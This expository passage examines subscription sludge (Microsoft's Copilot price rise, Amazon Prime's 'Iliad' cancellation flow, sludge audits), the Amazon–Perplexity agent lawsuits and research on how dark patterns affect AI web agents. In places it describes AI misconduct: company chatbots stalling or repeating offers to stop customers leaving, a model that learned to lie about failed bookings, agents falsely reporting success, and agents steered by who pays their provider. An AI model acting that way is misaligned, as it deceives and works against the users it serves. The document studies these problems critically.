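Ten days after the ACCC filed its case, Microsoft (2025) apologised. It accepted that it could have explained Classic, its plan without AI, more clearly to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel". It offered by email to refund the price difference to Australians who moved to Classic by 31 December. The default still favoured Microsoft, because subscribers who ignored the email stayed on the more expensive plan and got nothing back. Office Watch, a site for users of Microsoft's software, reported that some links in the refund emails didn't work, and Microsoft confirmed this.

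Microsoft is nevertheless fighting the case. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis, sets out Microsoft's defence. Microsoft admits that neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned Classic. But it argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" without new AI features, so the cancellation page was the right place for it. Microsoft also points out that the emails told people how to manage their subscriptions, and that a blog post and support article in January 2025 mentioned the switch.

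Microsoft's best argument is probably the January articles, which appeared before many subscribers had renewed. But Microsoft emailed subscribers about the price rise, and they would have had to search for an option they had no reason to suspect existed. Maddocks expects the defence to struggle, because a message that lists someone's choices can mislead by omitting one. The court had not decided the case when the firm wrote in July 2026.

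Italy's competition authority also opened an investigation in June 2026, as PYMNTS reports, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed in July. In Britain, Microsoft gave existing customers Copilot at no extra cost until their current subscription ended, then moved them to the more expensive plan unless they acted. That plan cost annual subscribers £25 a year more than Classic. This works like a free trial that renews automatically, except that the customers never signed up for the trial. The CMA has made no finding, and its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the date for its next update.

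### Limits, trials and memory

The lawyers Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, see the Copilot bundle as part of a wider trend of making money from AI through existing subscriptions. A provider that sells its assistant separately has other methods, most of which can also be used honestly.

Usage limits are the most common way assistants push upgrades. Every reply costs the provider money, so it is reasonable to restrict free users. A limit is harder to defend if the user can't tell when she will reach it. Suppose an assistant stops halfway through helping someone with a tax form and displays an upgrade button. She might pay $20 to avoid losing an hour's work, even if she would never have chosen the plan at the start of the month. A counter showing how many messages she had left would remove most of that pressure.

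When an assistant suggests an upgrade, its provider is advising the user to buy the provider's own product. The provider knows how much each person uses the assistant, so it can tell who would benefit from a bigger plan and who is paying for one they hardly use. If the assistant suggests upgrades to people who keep reaching their limit but never suggests a cheaper plan to people who stay well below theirs, the prompts serve the provider's interests.

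Companies profit when people forget to cancel free trials that renew as paid subscriptions. Einav and colleagues estimated that subscribers to other services were attentive to their subscriptions in an average of only 18% of months. At that rate, someone who forgot to end a free trial of a $20-a-month assistant would make about 4.6 payments (0.82 ÷ 0.18) before noticing, at a total cost of about $91. The cost might be lower for a product that people open every day, but daily users are less likely to have forgotten that they are paying.

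Users lose what an assistant remembers about them when they leave, which makes leaving hard even when cancelling is easy. The provider should therefore warn them about what they will lose. The warning is much more useful if it comes with a file of those memories that they can take to another assistant, because the file can prevent the loss.

There is little evidence on these practices in AI assistants. The Microsoft investigations concern emails and renewal notices, not anything Copilot said. A sales pitch from an assistant might work better than an email, but the ebook experiment didn't test this for upgrades, because its chatbots were selling other people's products.

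### Joining Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a membership that costs $14.99 a month in the United States and includes fast delivery and video streaming. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had signed up millions of people for Prime without their consent and then made it hard for them to leave.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a page about Prime that shoppers on a phone reached on the way to the checkout. A fixed panel filled the lower half of the screen and held a large yellow button, "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery with Prime", which started a membership when tapped. The text at the top gave the monthly price after the free trial but didn't mention that the membership would renew automatically. That was in small print below the "No thanks" link, hidden by the panel until the shopper scrolled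 down or tapped a small arrow. The arrow was next to the yellow button, so a shopper trying to read the terms could enrol by mistake.

Amazon enrolled the shopper in Prime before she had placed an order. On the next page, it congratulated her on starting her trial and showed an order total that did not include Prime. She could remove products from her basket there, but not Prime.

### Leaving Amazon Prime

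Amazon staff reportedly called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the press took as a reference to Homer's very long poem about a very long war. The FTC described a path with these stages:

1. **Finding the way out.** The member first had to find the page for managing Prime. Tom's Guide's *Amazon has reportedly made canceling Prime much harder* gives the route as either the account menu or a search, followed by a link marked "Update, cancel and more".
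2. **A button that didn't cancel.** The menu offered to share the member's benefits, to remind her before the next renewal, or to "End Membership". Pressing the last of these only opened the Iliad pages, according to the passages of the complaint in Freethought Blogs' *More on Amazon’s devious practices* (2023).
3. **A look back.** The first Iliad page summarised the member's "journey with Prime" and advertised the services she had used. Fortune (2023) notes that some of its links led out of the process altogether, so a member who clicked to read about a benefit was no longer cancelling. A message also warned her about the exclusive offers she would lose.
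4. **More offers.** Two more pages followed, and the FTC said members met several offers to continue along the way. They had to get through all three Iliad pages before they could cancel.

Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law* reports the complaint's allegation that cancelling Prime took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join.

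Amazon told Insider that the cancellation process was "simple and transparent", and that it only showed customers their choices and what those choices meant. A member about to lose free delivery might want to know when her benefits end and that Amazon could remind her before the next charge, but one page could have told her both. Amazon's defence doesn't explain why a button marked "End Membership" led to three more pages, or why reading about a benefit took her out of the process.

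B&T's *Amazon Prime Called Out For Its Dodgy Subscription Cancellation Process* cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, which say that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process in 2017. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to Prime may account for part of the fall. Some members may also have decided, on reflection, that Prime was worth keeping.

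### The settlement

Amazon settled in September 2025, two days after opening arguments, and agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC said the refunds would go to an estimated 35 million people who had joined Prime without wanting to or had trouble leaving. That averages about $43 each, or just under three months of membership. According to the FTC, Amazon's own documents included the remarks that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that leading people into unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer".

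Amazon must now give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must also state the price and renewal terms clearly during sign-up, and let people cancel by the method they used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay. These terms last ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*.

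Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company admitted no guilt and maintained that it works hard to make both joining and cancelling simple. Amazon also said the terms largely matched what it had already been doing for several years, according to California Insider. The same article puts Amazon's subscription revenue at more than $12 billion for the second quarter of 2025, a rate at which it takes in $2.5 billion in less than three weeks. The settlement is very large by the FTC's standards, but another company could look at those figures and conclude that making cancellation difficult is profitable even after a settlement.

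### When a chatbot handles the cancellation

A chatbot can make up each reply as it goes along, whereas Amazon had to design every Iliad page in advance. Suppose the woman in the phone-plan example took the $30 contract and, at the end of her two years, asks the network's assistant to cancel. The assistant could stall by asking for her account number, then asking for a recent bill, then telling her that the right department has closed for the day. It could answer "cancel my plan" with an article about changing plans, and send the same article again when she rephrases. Or it could make one offer after another, adjusting each to her reason for refusing the last.

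Evidence on how often companies' chatbots do this is much weaker than the evidence on cancellation pages. A customer's screenshots can show that a chatbot kept repeating itself, but not whether the company intended this or how many other customers gave up. The chatbot may simply work badly. To tell whether the behavior was intended, an investigator would need to see the chatbot's instructions and how the company measures its performance. A company that trains or selects its chatbot by the share of customers who stay rewards delay, even if nobody instructed the chatbot to delay customers. Williams and colleagues' model learned to lie about failed bookings in much the same way, after being trained only on user approval.

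De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye experiments at least suggest what to look for. When a user tries to cancel, the assistant's version of "one more thing to say" might be "Before I close your account, can I check something on your last bill?" But people in those experiments had nothing at stake when they stayed to chat. Someone paying $30 a month has more reason to insist on leaving, so the effect could be smaller.

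A chatbot could also make leaving easier than a website does. A customer could write "Cancel my plan at the end of the month" instead of hunting for the right menu, and an assistant with access to the account could schedule the cancellation and confirm the date in its first reply. The same software can also make leaving harder, so how it is set up depends on what the company wants.

### How to run a sludge audit

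Sunstein has urged companies and governments to check their own procedures for sludge. A basic sludge audit of a subscription has four steps:

1. List everything a person has to do to join and everything she has to do to leave, including finding the right page.
2. Time both with ordinary users, on phones as well as computers.
3. Record how many people drop out at each step.
4. Compare the two lists, and ask what customers would lose if each extra step on the way out disappeared.

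The table shows the result for an invented assistant that costs $20 a month. Joining takes two screens and 30 seconds, while leaving takes six screens. Of the people who reach each leaving screen, 90% go on to the next.

| Screen on the way out | Typical time | Still cancelling, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Find "Manage plan" in the settings | 60 seconds | 90 |
| Give a reason for leaving | 20 seconds | 81 |
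| Read a summary of past use | 15 seconds | 73 |
| Decline a half-price offer | 20 seconds | 66 |
| Read a warning about lost memory | 15 seconds | 59 |
| Confirm | 10 seconds | 53 |

Suppose cancelling a $20-a-month subscription takes six screens, and 90% of people continue past each one. Each screen looks like a minor obstacle, but only 53% of people finish (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If the other 47% each pay for three more months, the provider collects an extra $60 from each, or about $28 per attempted cancellation. With only the first and last screens, 81% would finish and the provider would collect about $11. The four middle screens therefore bring in about $17 per attempt, or $1.7 million a year if 100,000 people try to cancel. A manager who proposed removing them would have to explain how to replace that revenue.

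Some of the seven people who stop at the half-price offer may be happy to pay $10 a month instead of $20. To find out how many people the screens helped, the provider could give a random half of its customers the short route and see who rejoins. If the long route mostly prevents mistaken cancellations, people who left by the short route should rejoin more often.

An audit should record which plans and prices customers can see at each stage, as well as the number of steps. Counting steps alone would have missed what Microsoft did, because the route to the Classic plan was short. Recording the visible plans would have shown that Microsoft listed Classic for customers who cancelled but left it out of emails to customers who were about to renew.

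Auditing a chatbot takes more work because its replies vary. The auditor should make the same request many times in different words, and count the messages between the first clear request and the confirmation. The auditor should also record how often the chatbot repeats a question or makes another offer after a refusal, and check the next bill to see whether the payments stopped. Outsiders can do all of this with test accounts, but only the company knows how many real customers gave up, so a regulator would have to ask for those figures.

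### The case for one retention offer

A retention offer can benefit both parties. Suppose an assistant is worth $15 a month to a user, but she pays $20, so she is right to cancel. Serving her costs the provider $6. If the provider offers her the plan for $12, she gains $3 a month compared with leaving and the provider gains $6. If she is only going away for the summer, she might also welcome an offer to pause her subscription. A rule against all such offers would prevent these gains.

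A provider that can make five offers to a customer who is trying to cancel has a reason to start with a poor one and improve it only for people who persist, so the least patient customers get the worst deal or give up. If it were limited to one offer, it would have to begin with a good one. A fair version would put that single offer on the same screen as a working cancel button, and let the customer decline it by pressing the button.

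Even a single offer is a bit unfair to people who never threaten to leave. They pay full price while more attentive customers get the discount, much as the inattentive guests in the hotel model subsidised the others. Such discounts are ordinary haggling, and they seem tolerable as long as the company is honest about its standard plans. Microsoft's "retention offer" is harder to defend, because when the company wrote to subscribers about what would happen to their plans, it left out the cheaper one.

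The limit is also easy to apply to a chatbot, whose instructions can allow it to make one offer and require it to cancel as soon as the customer declines. An auditor can test this by declining once and checking whether the chatbot cancels.

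## Can a user's own AI agent get past sludge?

A user-side AI agent opens web pages, clicks and fills in forms on a person's behalf. It can decline a retention offer as many times as a company's chatbot repeats it. Counter-sludge here means using such an agent to remove or absorb friction that a company has put in the user's way.

### Why friction might stop working

Sludge works because people have little time and attention. Suppose a shop owes a customer a $15 refund, and claiming it takes 40 minutes. If she values her time at $24 an hour, the claim costs her $16, so she is right to give up. An agent that needs two minutes of her attention and 50 cents' worth of computing cuts that cost to $1.30, which makes almost any refund worth claiming. The same reasoning applies to comparing prices, refusing tracking and cancelling subscriptions. An agent could also check every month whether she still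 uses each service she pays for, which few people do.

The legal scholars Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren described this prospect in their 2017 article "Algorithmic Consumers", before language models could do any of it. Their algorithmic consumer is a program that chooses and buys products for a person, which reduces the effort she spends searching and her exposure to sellers' persuasion.

Some friction does more than take up people's time, though. If a company demands a passport scan before it will process a request, an agent can upload the scan quickly, but the company still gets a copy of the user's passport.

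### Handing over a cancellation

Suppose a user tells her agent to cancel her subscription to the hypothetical $20-a-month assistant from the sludge audit, whose cancellation process has six screens. Her instruction doesn't specify whether the agent should accept a half-price offer, wait until the end of the month she has paid for, or save her data first. The agent has to guess unless it asks her, and asking about all three brings back some of the friction.

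Next, the agent has to get into her account. She can log in herself and let the agent work in her browser, or she can give her password to the company that runs the agent. Sharing the password is more convenient, but the account may hold her card details and address. The login may also fail if the service sends a code to her phone.

The agent then has to find the right page and get through the screens. A label can mislead it, as when Amazon's "End Membership" button only opened more pages. The service may also require it to prove that it is human, or accept cancellations only by phone.

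Finally, the agent has to make sure the cancellation went through. A page reading "We're sorry to see you go" may still have a confirm button at the bottom. The agent should save the confirmation and check her next card statement.

### A test on 456 data brokers

The best evidence on how agents cope with this kind of obstacle comes from a related task. Californian law lets people ask companies what personal information they hold. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, sent an agent running on GPT-5 to the websites of 456 data brokers, which collect and sell such information. The agent had to find out how to make a request, open the form and reveal every field, then report which of eight dark patterns it had met. A person had already done the same on 100 of the sites.

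The agent finished on 87% of those 100 sites and on 79% of the other 356, at an average cost of about 52 cents per site. The failures had these causes:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Browser crashes, network faults and timeouts | 26.7% |
| CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and other security checks | 25.8% |
| The agent found the form but didn't reveal all of it | 24.4% |
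| The agent couldn't find a way to make a request | 10.1% |
| Instructions in a format it couldn't use, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| The agent's own planning broke down | 5.1% |

Models newer than GPT-5 should handle the forms better, but better reasoning won't fix a dropped connection. The researchers also chose not to disguise the agent or get around security checks, and a consumer product that did either might finish more often.

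The agent's judgements about dark patterns were less reliable than its best score suggests. With the best instructions, which included worked examples, 86.7% of its yes-or-no answers matched those of the human annotators. The researchers drew many of those examples from the same 100 sites they tested it on, which probably inflated the score. Without examples, the agent scored 70.8%. A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 63%, because the error rates that Sun and colleagues report imply that the annotators found a pattern in only about 37% of cases.

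The agent recognised 91% of the cases in which a site added unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of those in which a site hid information. An agent with that weakness could click through every screen and still miss a cheaper plan, like the one Microsoft left out of its emails. These judgements are also hard for people, and the two annotators agreed only moderately until they had discussed their differences.

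Neither the agent nor the annotators submitted any requests, so the study can't show whether the brokers would have answered. Sun and colleagues cite research by Tran and others that followed opt-out requests to completion and found that many failed, had an unclear outcome or needed excessive extra steps. On about half the sites where the agent finished, it also reported barriers such as demands for government identification or a biometric check, which a person might well want to decide about herself.

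Other researchers have built tools that only detect dark patterns and leave the clicking to the user. Zinke-Wehlmann's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* reviews 28 studies and reports promising results from tools that analyse screenshots or a page's code. But most can't track what happens across several pages, so they would miss much of what makes cancelling difficult.

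### When the agent wrongly reports success

The agent's own software reported that the agent had finished on 89% of the 356 sites, 10 percentage points more than the true figure. In some cases the agent had stopped partway through a form. A user who believes such a false report will stop trying to cancel.

If an agent handled the $20 subscription as well as this one handled the brokers, then out of 100 attempts it would cancel 79, admit failure on 11 and wrongly report success on 10. In the sludge audit, 53% of people got through the six screens by themselves. If the 11 users told of the failure did equally well, about 6 of them would cancel. That would leave 15 people still paying, compared with 47 without agents. If each made three extra monthly payments, the provider's gain would fall from $28 per attempted cancellation to about $9.

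So even a flawed agent would remove most of what the company gains from its obstacles. But 10 of the 15 people still paying do so because of false reports, and they may pay for much longer than three months. Checking the next card statement would be an easy improvement.

Users also depend on companies to describe their agents accurately. DoNotPay, an American subscription service for dealing with parking fines, refunds and legal paperwork, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its legal work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal features. The case concerned legal documents, but people who use an agent to cancel subscriptions face a similar difficulty. They buy the service because they can't or don't want to do the work themselves,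 so it is hard for them to tell when it has been done badly.

### How companies can respond

In the example, the agent costs the provider about $19 per attempted cancellation, or $1.9 million if 100,000 people try to leave in a year. The provider could remove the obstacles or spend some of that money on stopping the agents.

A company's simplest response to users' agents is to block them. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to stop it from shopping there. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw a popup warning that access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage, where the agent can use them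 without seeing them.

A company can also demand proof that a human is present, or redesign its pages to make them harder for agents to navigate. For example, it could split a form across several pages, which agents handled poorly in the data broker test. If the company handles cancellations by chatbot, it can prolong the conversation. The agent won't get tired, but its provider pays for every reply. A conversation ten times as expensive as a visit to a data broker would cost about $5, which is still worth paying to end a $20 monthly charge. But a provider that earns a flat fee might set its agent to give up sooner.

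Companies have honest reasons for some of these checks. A thief with a stolen password could also send an agent, and a shop that receives thousands of automated refund claims will want to know which are genuine. One way to judge a check is to see whether the company also applies it to people signing up. If an agent can sign someone up and enter her card details, but only a human can cancel, security is probably not the main reason for the check.

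### Amazon against Perplexity

A lawsuit over Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, concerns whether a company may turn agents away. Comet has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its shop about a year before the lawsuit, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. In a letter dated 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly, and it sued four days later.

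Amazon argues that outside services that buy things for customers should work openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says Comet makes shopping worse. CX Dive quotes complaints from Amazon's side that shopping agents often get prices and delivery estimates wrong and have no information about a customer's shopping history.

Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose their own assistant and that Amazon is protecting its advertising. Perplexity said AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

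Neither side's account is quite right. A delivery app runs its own marketplace, whereas Comet goes where its user sends it and uses her account, which is closer to sending a friend with a shopping list. Unlike a friend, though, Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the account and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Advertising can also influence agents, as it did the shopping agent that favoured products in sponsored slots.

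On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected, but the appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

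On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. It reasoned that the hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which here was the user. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. A ban "would impair consumer choice", they added, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

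The decision was a narrow victory for users. The court said it was not creating new rules for AI agents, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. So a customer who sends an agent may be breaking a contract even if she isn't hacking, and the company could close her account. That would matter little to someone who only wants to cancel, unless the account also holds years of purchases.

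In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that courts will now have to look closely at how much the agent's provider does itself. If the provider does too much, a court may treat it as the one gaining access. An agent that runs on its provider's servers while the user sleeps could therefore have a weaker legal position than one that runs in her browser, even though the server-based agent would save her more trouble.

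The appeals court refused to reconsider in September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 a federal judge cut parts of that complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The March order is no longer in effect, but the courts have not decided whether a shop can use its terms of service to keep out its customers' agents.

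### Who pays the agent?

An agent can work against a company's interests and still not work entirely for its user. Suppose the woman with the phone plan has reached the end of her contract and asks an agent whether to switch networks. Other networks pay the agent's provider $40 for each new customer, and the provider earns nothing if she stays. If switching would leave her $20 worse off, then under the earlier model the provider will advise her to stay only if it gives her interests a weight of more than 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or two thirds. Otherwise, the agent might cancel her old contract without any trouble but move her to a worse one.

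This conflict may be harder to notice than it would be on a shopping site, because a user who delegates the whole task may never see the alternatives. Asking for a neutral comparison table, which worked well against recommendations of sponsored flights, could also help here, as long as the table includes the option of not switching.

A provider could instead take a share of whatever it saves the user. This would give it a good reason to pursue refunds and end unused subscriptions. But it would earn more by recovering an overcharge than by preventing one, and it would have little reason to pursue small claims. A flat subscription fee avoids both problems, but users can forget to cancel it when they no longer need the agent.

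Users may also give up their data in exchange for an agent's help. In November 2026, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company, alleging that the browser sent it the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off the browser's own tracking setting and had not opened the assistant. These are only allegations, and IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that the complaint doesn't establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising.

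Access to good agents may be unequal too. An agent that costs $10 a month is worth buying only for someone who would otherwise lose more than $120 a year to sludge. A family with a dozen subscriptions might easily lose that much, but someone with two might not, even if a forgotten $8 charge hurts her more than a larger one hurts the family. She would have to rely on a free agent, which somebody else is paying for, or deal with the sludge herself. As in the hotel example, companies could keep their obstacles as long as enough of their customers have no agent.

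## Do dark patterns work on AI agents?

A user-side agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, so designs that exploit those feelings should affect it less. But many dark patterns work because the user misses or misreads something, and an agent can make the same mistakes. If it does, the user may not find out about an unwanted charge until she reads her card statement.

### How an agent reads a page

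Popular web agents work in much the same cycle, which Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. The agent's software captures the page as a screenshot, code or both. It often shortens the code, or uses a simplified outline that browsers produce for assistive technology such as screen readers. It sends this to a language model with the user's request, and the model picks one action, such as clicking a button or typing a word. The software carries out the action and repeats the cycle until the model marks the task as finished.

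An agent can do all of this competently and still accept an extra that the shop has preselected. If a user asks for a bouquet and premium delivery is already ticked, every action the model picks may be a sensible step towards buying the bouquet without any of them unticking the delivery. Hidden information causes a similar problem. If a fee appears only after a click, the screenshot won't show it and may give the model no reason to click.

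Tricky wording can defeat an agent even when it recognises the trick. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) describes a website that asked whether the user opposed not allowing it to share her data. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive and correctly worked out that opposing meant allowing, but it still chose "yes", which allowed the sharing.

The form in which an agent receives the page also matters. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that used only screenshots with three that also received page code. The screenshot-only agents avoided about 66% of pop-up ads, while the others avoided 93% to 100%, apparently because the code listed close buttons that were hard to see on the screen. The screenshot-only agents did better with ads disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% compared with 45% to 69% for the others. In some of these cases, the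 other agents' software had outlined the fake button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the recordings make the explanations plausible.

### Three tests with different results

The table compares three tests of dark patterns on web agents. The last two columns show how often the dark patterns worked.

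| Test | Websites | Agents | Worked on agents | Worked on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 55 real sites with added dark patterns | 5 | 32–38% | 33% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 4 invented sites | 6 | 12–72% | – |
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated pages | 600 tasks | 6 | 60–79% | 31% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, saved copies of real pages | 100 tasks | 6 | 55–71% | 33% |

Guo's team wrote a browser extension that added 123 dark patterns to live sites such as Amazon and Booking.com, and set 313 tasks that led past them. They told the 29 human participants only that it was a simulated shopping study, and 25 of them believed the dark patterns came from the sites themselves. Overall, the researchers found no detectable difference between people and agents. Both did well against some designs and badly against others:

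| Dark pattern | People avoided it | Agents avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| A more prominent button for the company's choice | 100% | 95–100% |
| A step that only looks compulsory | 92% | 83–92% |
| Fake claims of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up ad | 86% | 66–100% |
| Wording that makes refusal shameful | 85% | 83–97% |
| Disguised ad | 60% | 45–84% |
| Tricky wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% |
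| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |

Open pressure rarely worked on either group, while designs that relied on inattention usually did. The hidden-information result looks worse than it is, because the test counted a failure whenever somebody didn't open a link to an extra fee, but a real shopper might still notice the fee at checkout. The participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so an agent that matches them may do better than many of the people who would use it.

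Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on or off. In the main test, all six agents ran on GPT-4o, and a single dark pattern worked 41% of the time on average. Agent-E had the lowest rate, at 12%, but failed 70% of its tasks. The researchers also watched a sample of recordings in which weak agents failed their task without falling for the dark pattern. Most of these agents had got stuck or given up before the dark pattern could work.

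Incompetence may not explain the whole difference. The dark pattern worked in about 28% of the tasks that Agent-E completed, compared with 77% for the much more capable BrowserUse. But Agent-E may have completed only the easier tasks, so this doesn't show that it was better at recognising tricks.

Cuvin's team found that dark patterns worked much more often on agents than on people. The gap was widest for claims about what other customers were buying or viewing, which worked on people 18% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time. Obstruction worked on people 44% of the time and on agents 86% to 100% of the time. The agents' ability to persist evidently didn't help them much, but the test stopped each agent after 15 steps, which may have given it little chance to keep trying.

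### Why the rates differ

Differences between models can't explain the gap between the *SusBench* and *DECEPTICON* results. Both papers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and dark patterns worked on these models about twice as often in *DECEPTICON*. People did almost equally well in the two tests, so the dark patterns in *DECEPTICON* seem to have been harder specifically for agents.

One likely reason for the gap is how Cuvin's team generated its pages. Software created a page, an agent attempted the task, and the software used the result to make the dark pattern more effective. The researchers ran this process only once, to avoid tailoring the pages too closely to one agent, and people checked the results. Still, the process favours traps that catch agents. This can't be the full explanation, because saved copies of real pages produced a similar gap.

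The tests also define failure differently. In Guo and colleagues' test, a shopper could dismiss a fake popularity claim by clicking "No, thanks". Some of Cuvin's tasks asked for "the best" product, and an agent with no other information may reasonably treat popularity or a discount as evidence of quality. In one case, an agent chose an air fryer marked down to $882.90 over another sold at $882.90 without a discount, so the sales tactic worked but the user paid no more.

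Finally, the software around the model matters, since results for agents running on GPT-4o ranged from 12% to 72%. A single figure for how often AI agents fall for dark patterns therefore means very little unless the task, the scoring and the software are also given.

### Do more capable models resist better?

Cuvin and colleagues claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. Across four sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5-VL, dark patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later took it as a hint that the product might be good.

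Their other results fit the claim less well. Extra reasoning made no difference to OpenAI's o3, and dark patterns worked less often on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks. In at least half of its attempts, it neither reached the goal nor triggered the dark pattern, so it often avoided the pattern because it failed to get far enough in the task.

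*CAVEAT*, which tested agents on 2026 models, found the opposite trend. Its agents shopped on nine simulated marketplaces, and each task had one product that best met the user's request. Across five model families, agents bought that product 78.6% of the time in neutral shops and 17.3% of the time when the shops used eight kinds of steering, including sponsored placement and fees that appeared late. On one marketplace, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting never bought the best product when the shop steered it. GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its rate to 90%.

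Cuvin's test counts an agent that can't work the website as having avoided the dark pattern, which favors weak models. *CAVEAT* counts the same agent as having failed to buy the best product, which favors strong ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes in the neutral version of *CAVEAT*'s shop even on low effort, so its improvement with more reasoning does look like better resistance to steering.

This resistance disappeared when the researchers made the shop much larger. With 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results, Sol on high effort bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral shop, but in none of its 50 attempts in the steering shop. In the steering shop, it always stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. These purchases may not have been disastrous, but the steering had effectively limited the agent's choice to the products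 on that page.

A capable model can also fall for a more obvious trick. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5.1 in a shop where the checkout total could be 20% too high. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring pop-ups and banners, but it consistently missed the changed totals and paid them. The standard measure of task completion counted these purchases as successes because the right product had reached the checkout, so a company that tracks only completed tasks would not notice the overcharging.

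### What sways a shopping agent

A shop can influence what an agent buys without deceiving it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured the effects of ordinary shop design by showing three AI models from 2025 pages of eight products in two rows. It randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and badges. The models were asked only for a good product in a category.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row, but their choices varied by column. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. An "Overall Pick" badge, which shows that the shop endorses the product, raised a 10% chance of selection to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. With Gemini, a seller could more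 than double the price of a product with this badge without losing sales. A "Sponsored" badge lowered a 10% chance of selection to between 8% and 9%.

Sponsors usually pay for a better position as well, which can outweigh the penalty for the "Sponsored" badge. The researchers estimated a score for each product, with the chance of selection proportional to *e* raised to that score. For Claude, the top row adds 1.224 and the badge subtracts 0.135, a net gain of 1.089, which multiplies the product's odds by *e*^1.089, or about 3. A product with a 10% chance in the bottom row would have about a 25% chance as a sponsored product in the top row, ignoring the effect on whichever product it displaces. The same calculation gives about 20% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Gemini, where the badge nearly cancels the benefit of the position.

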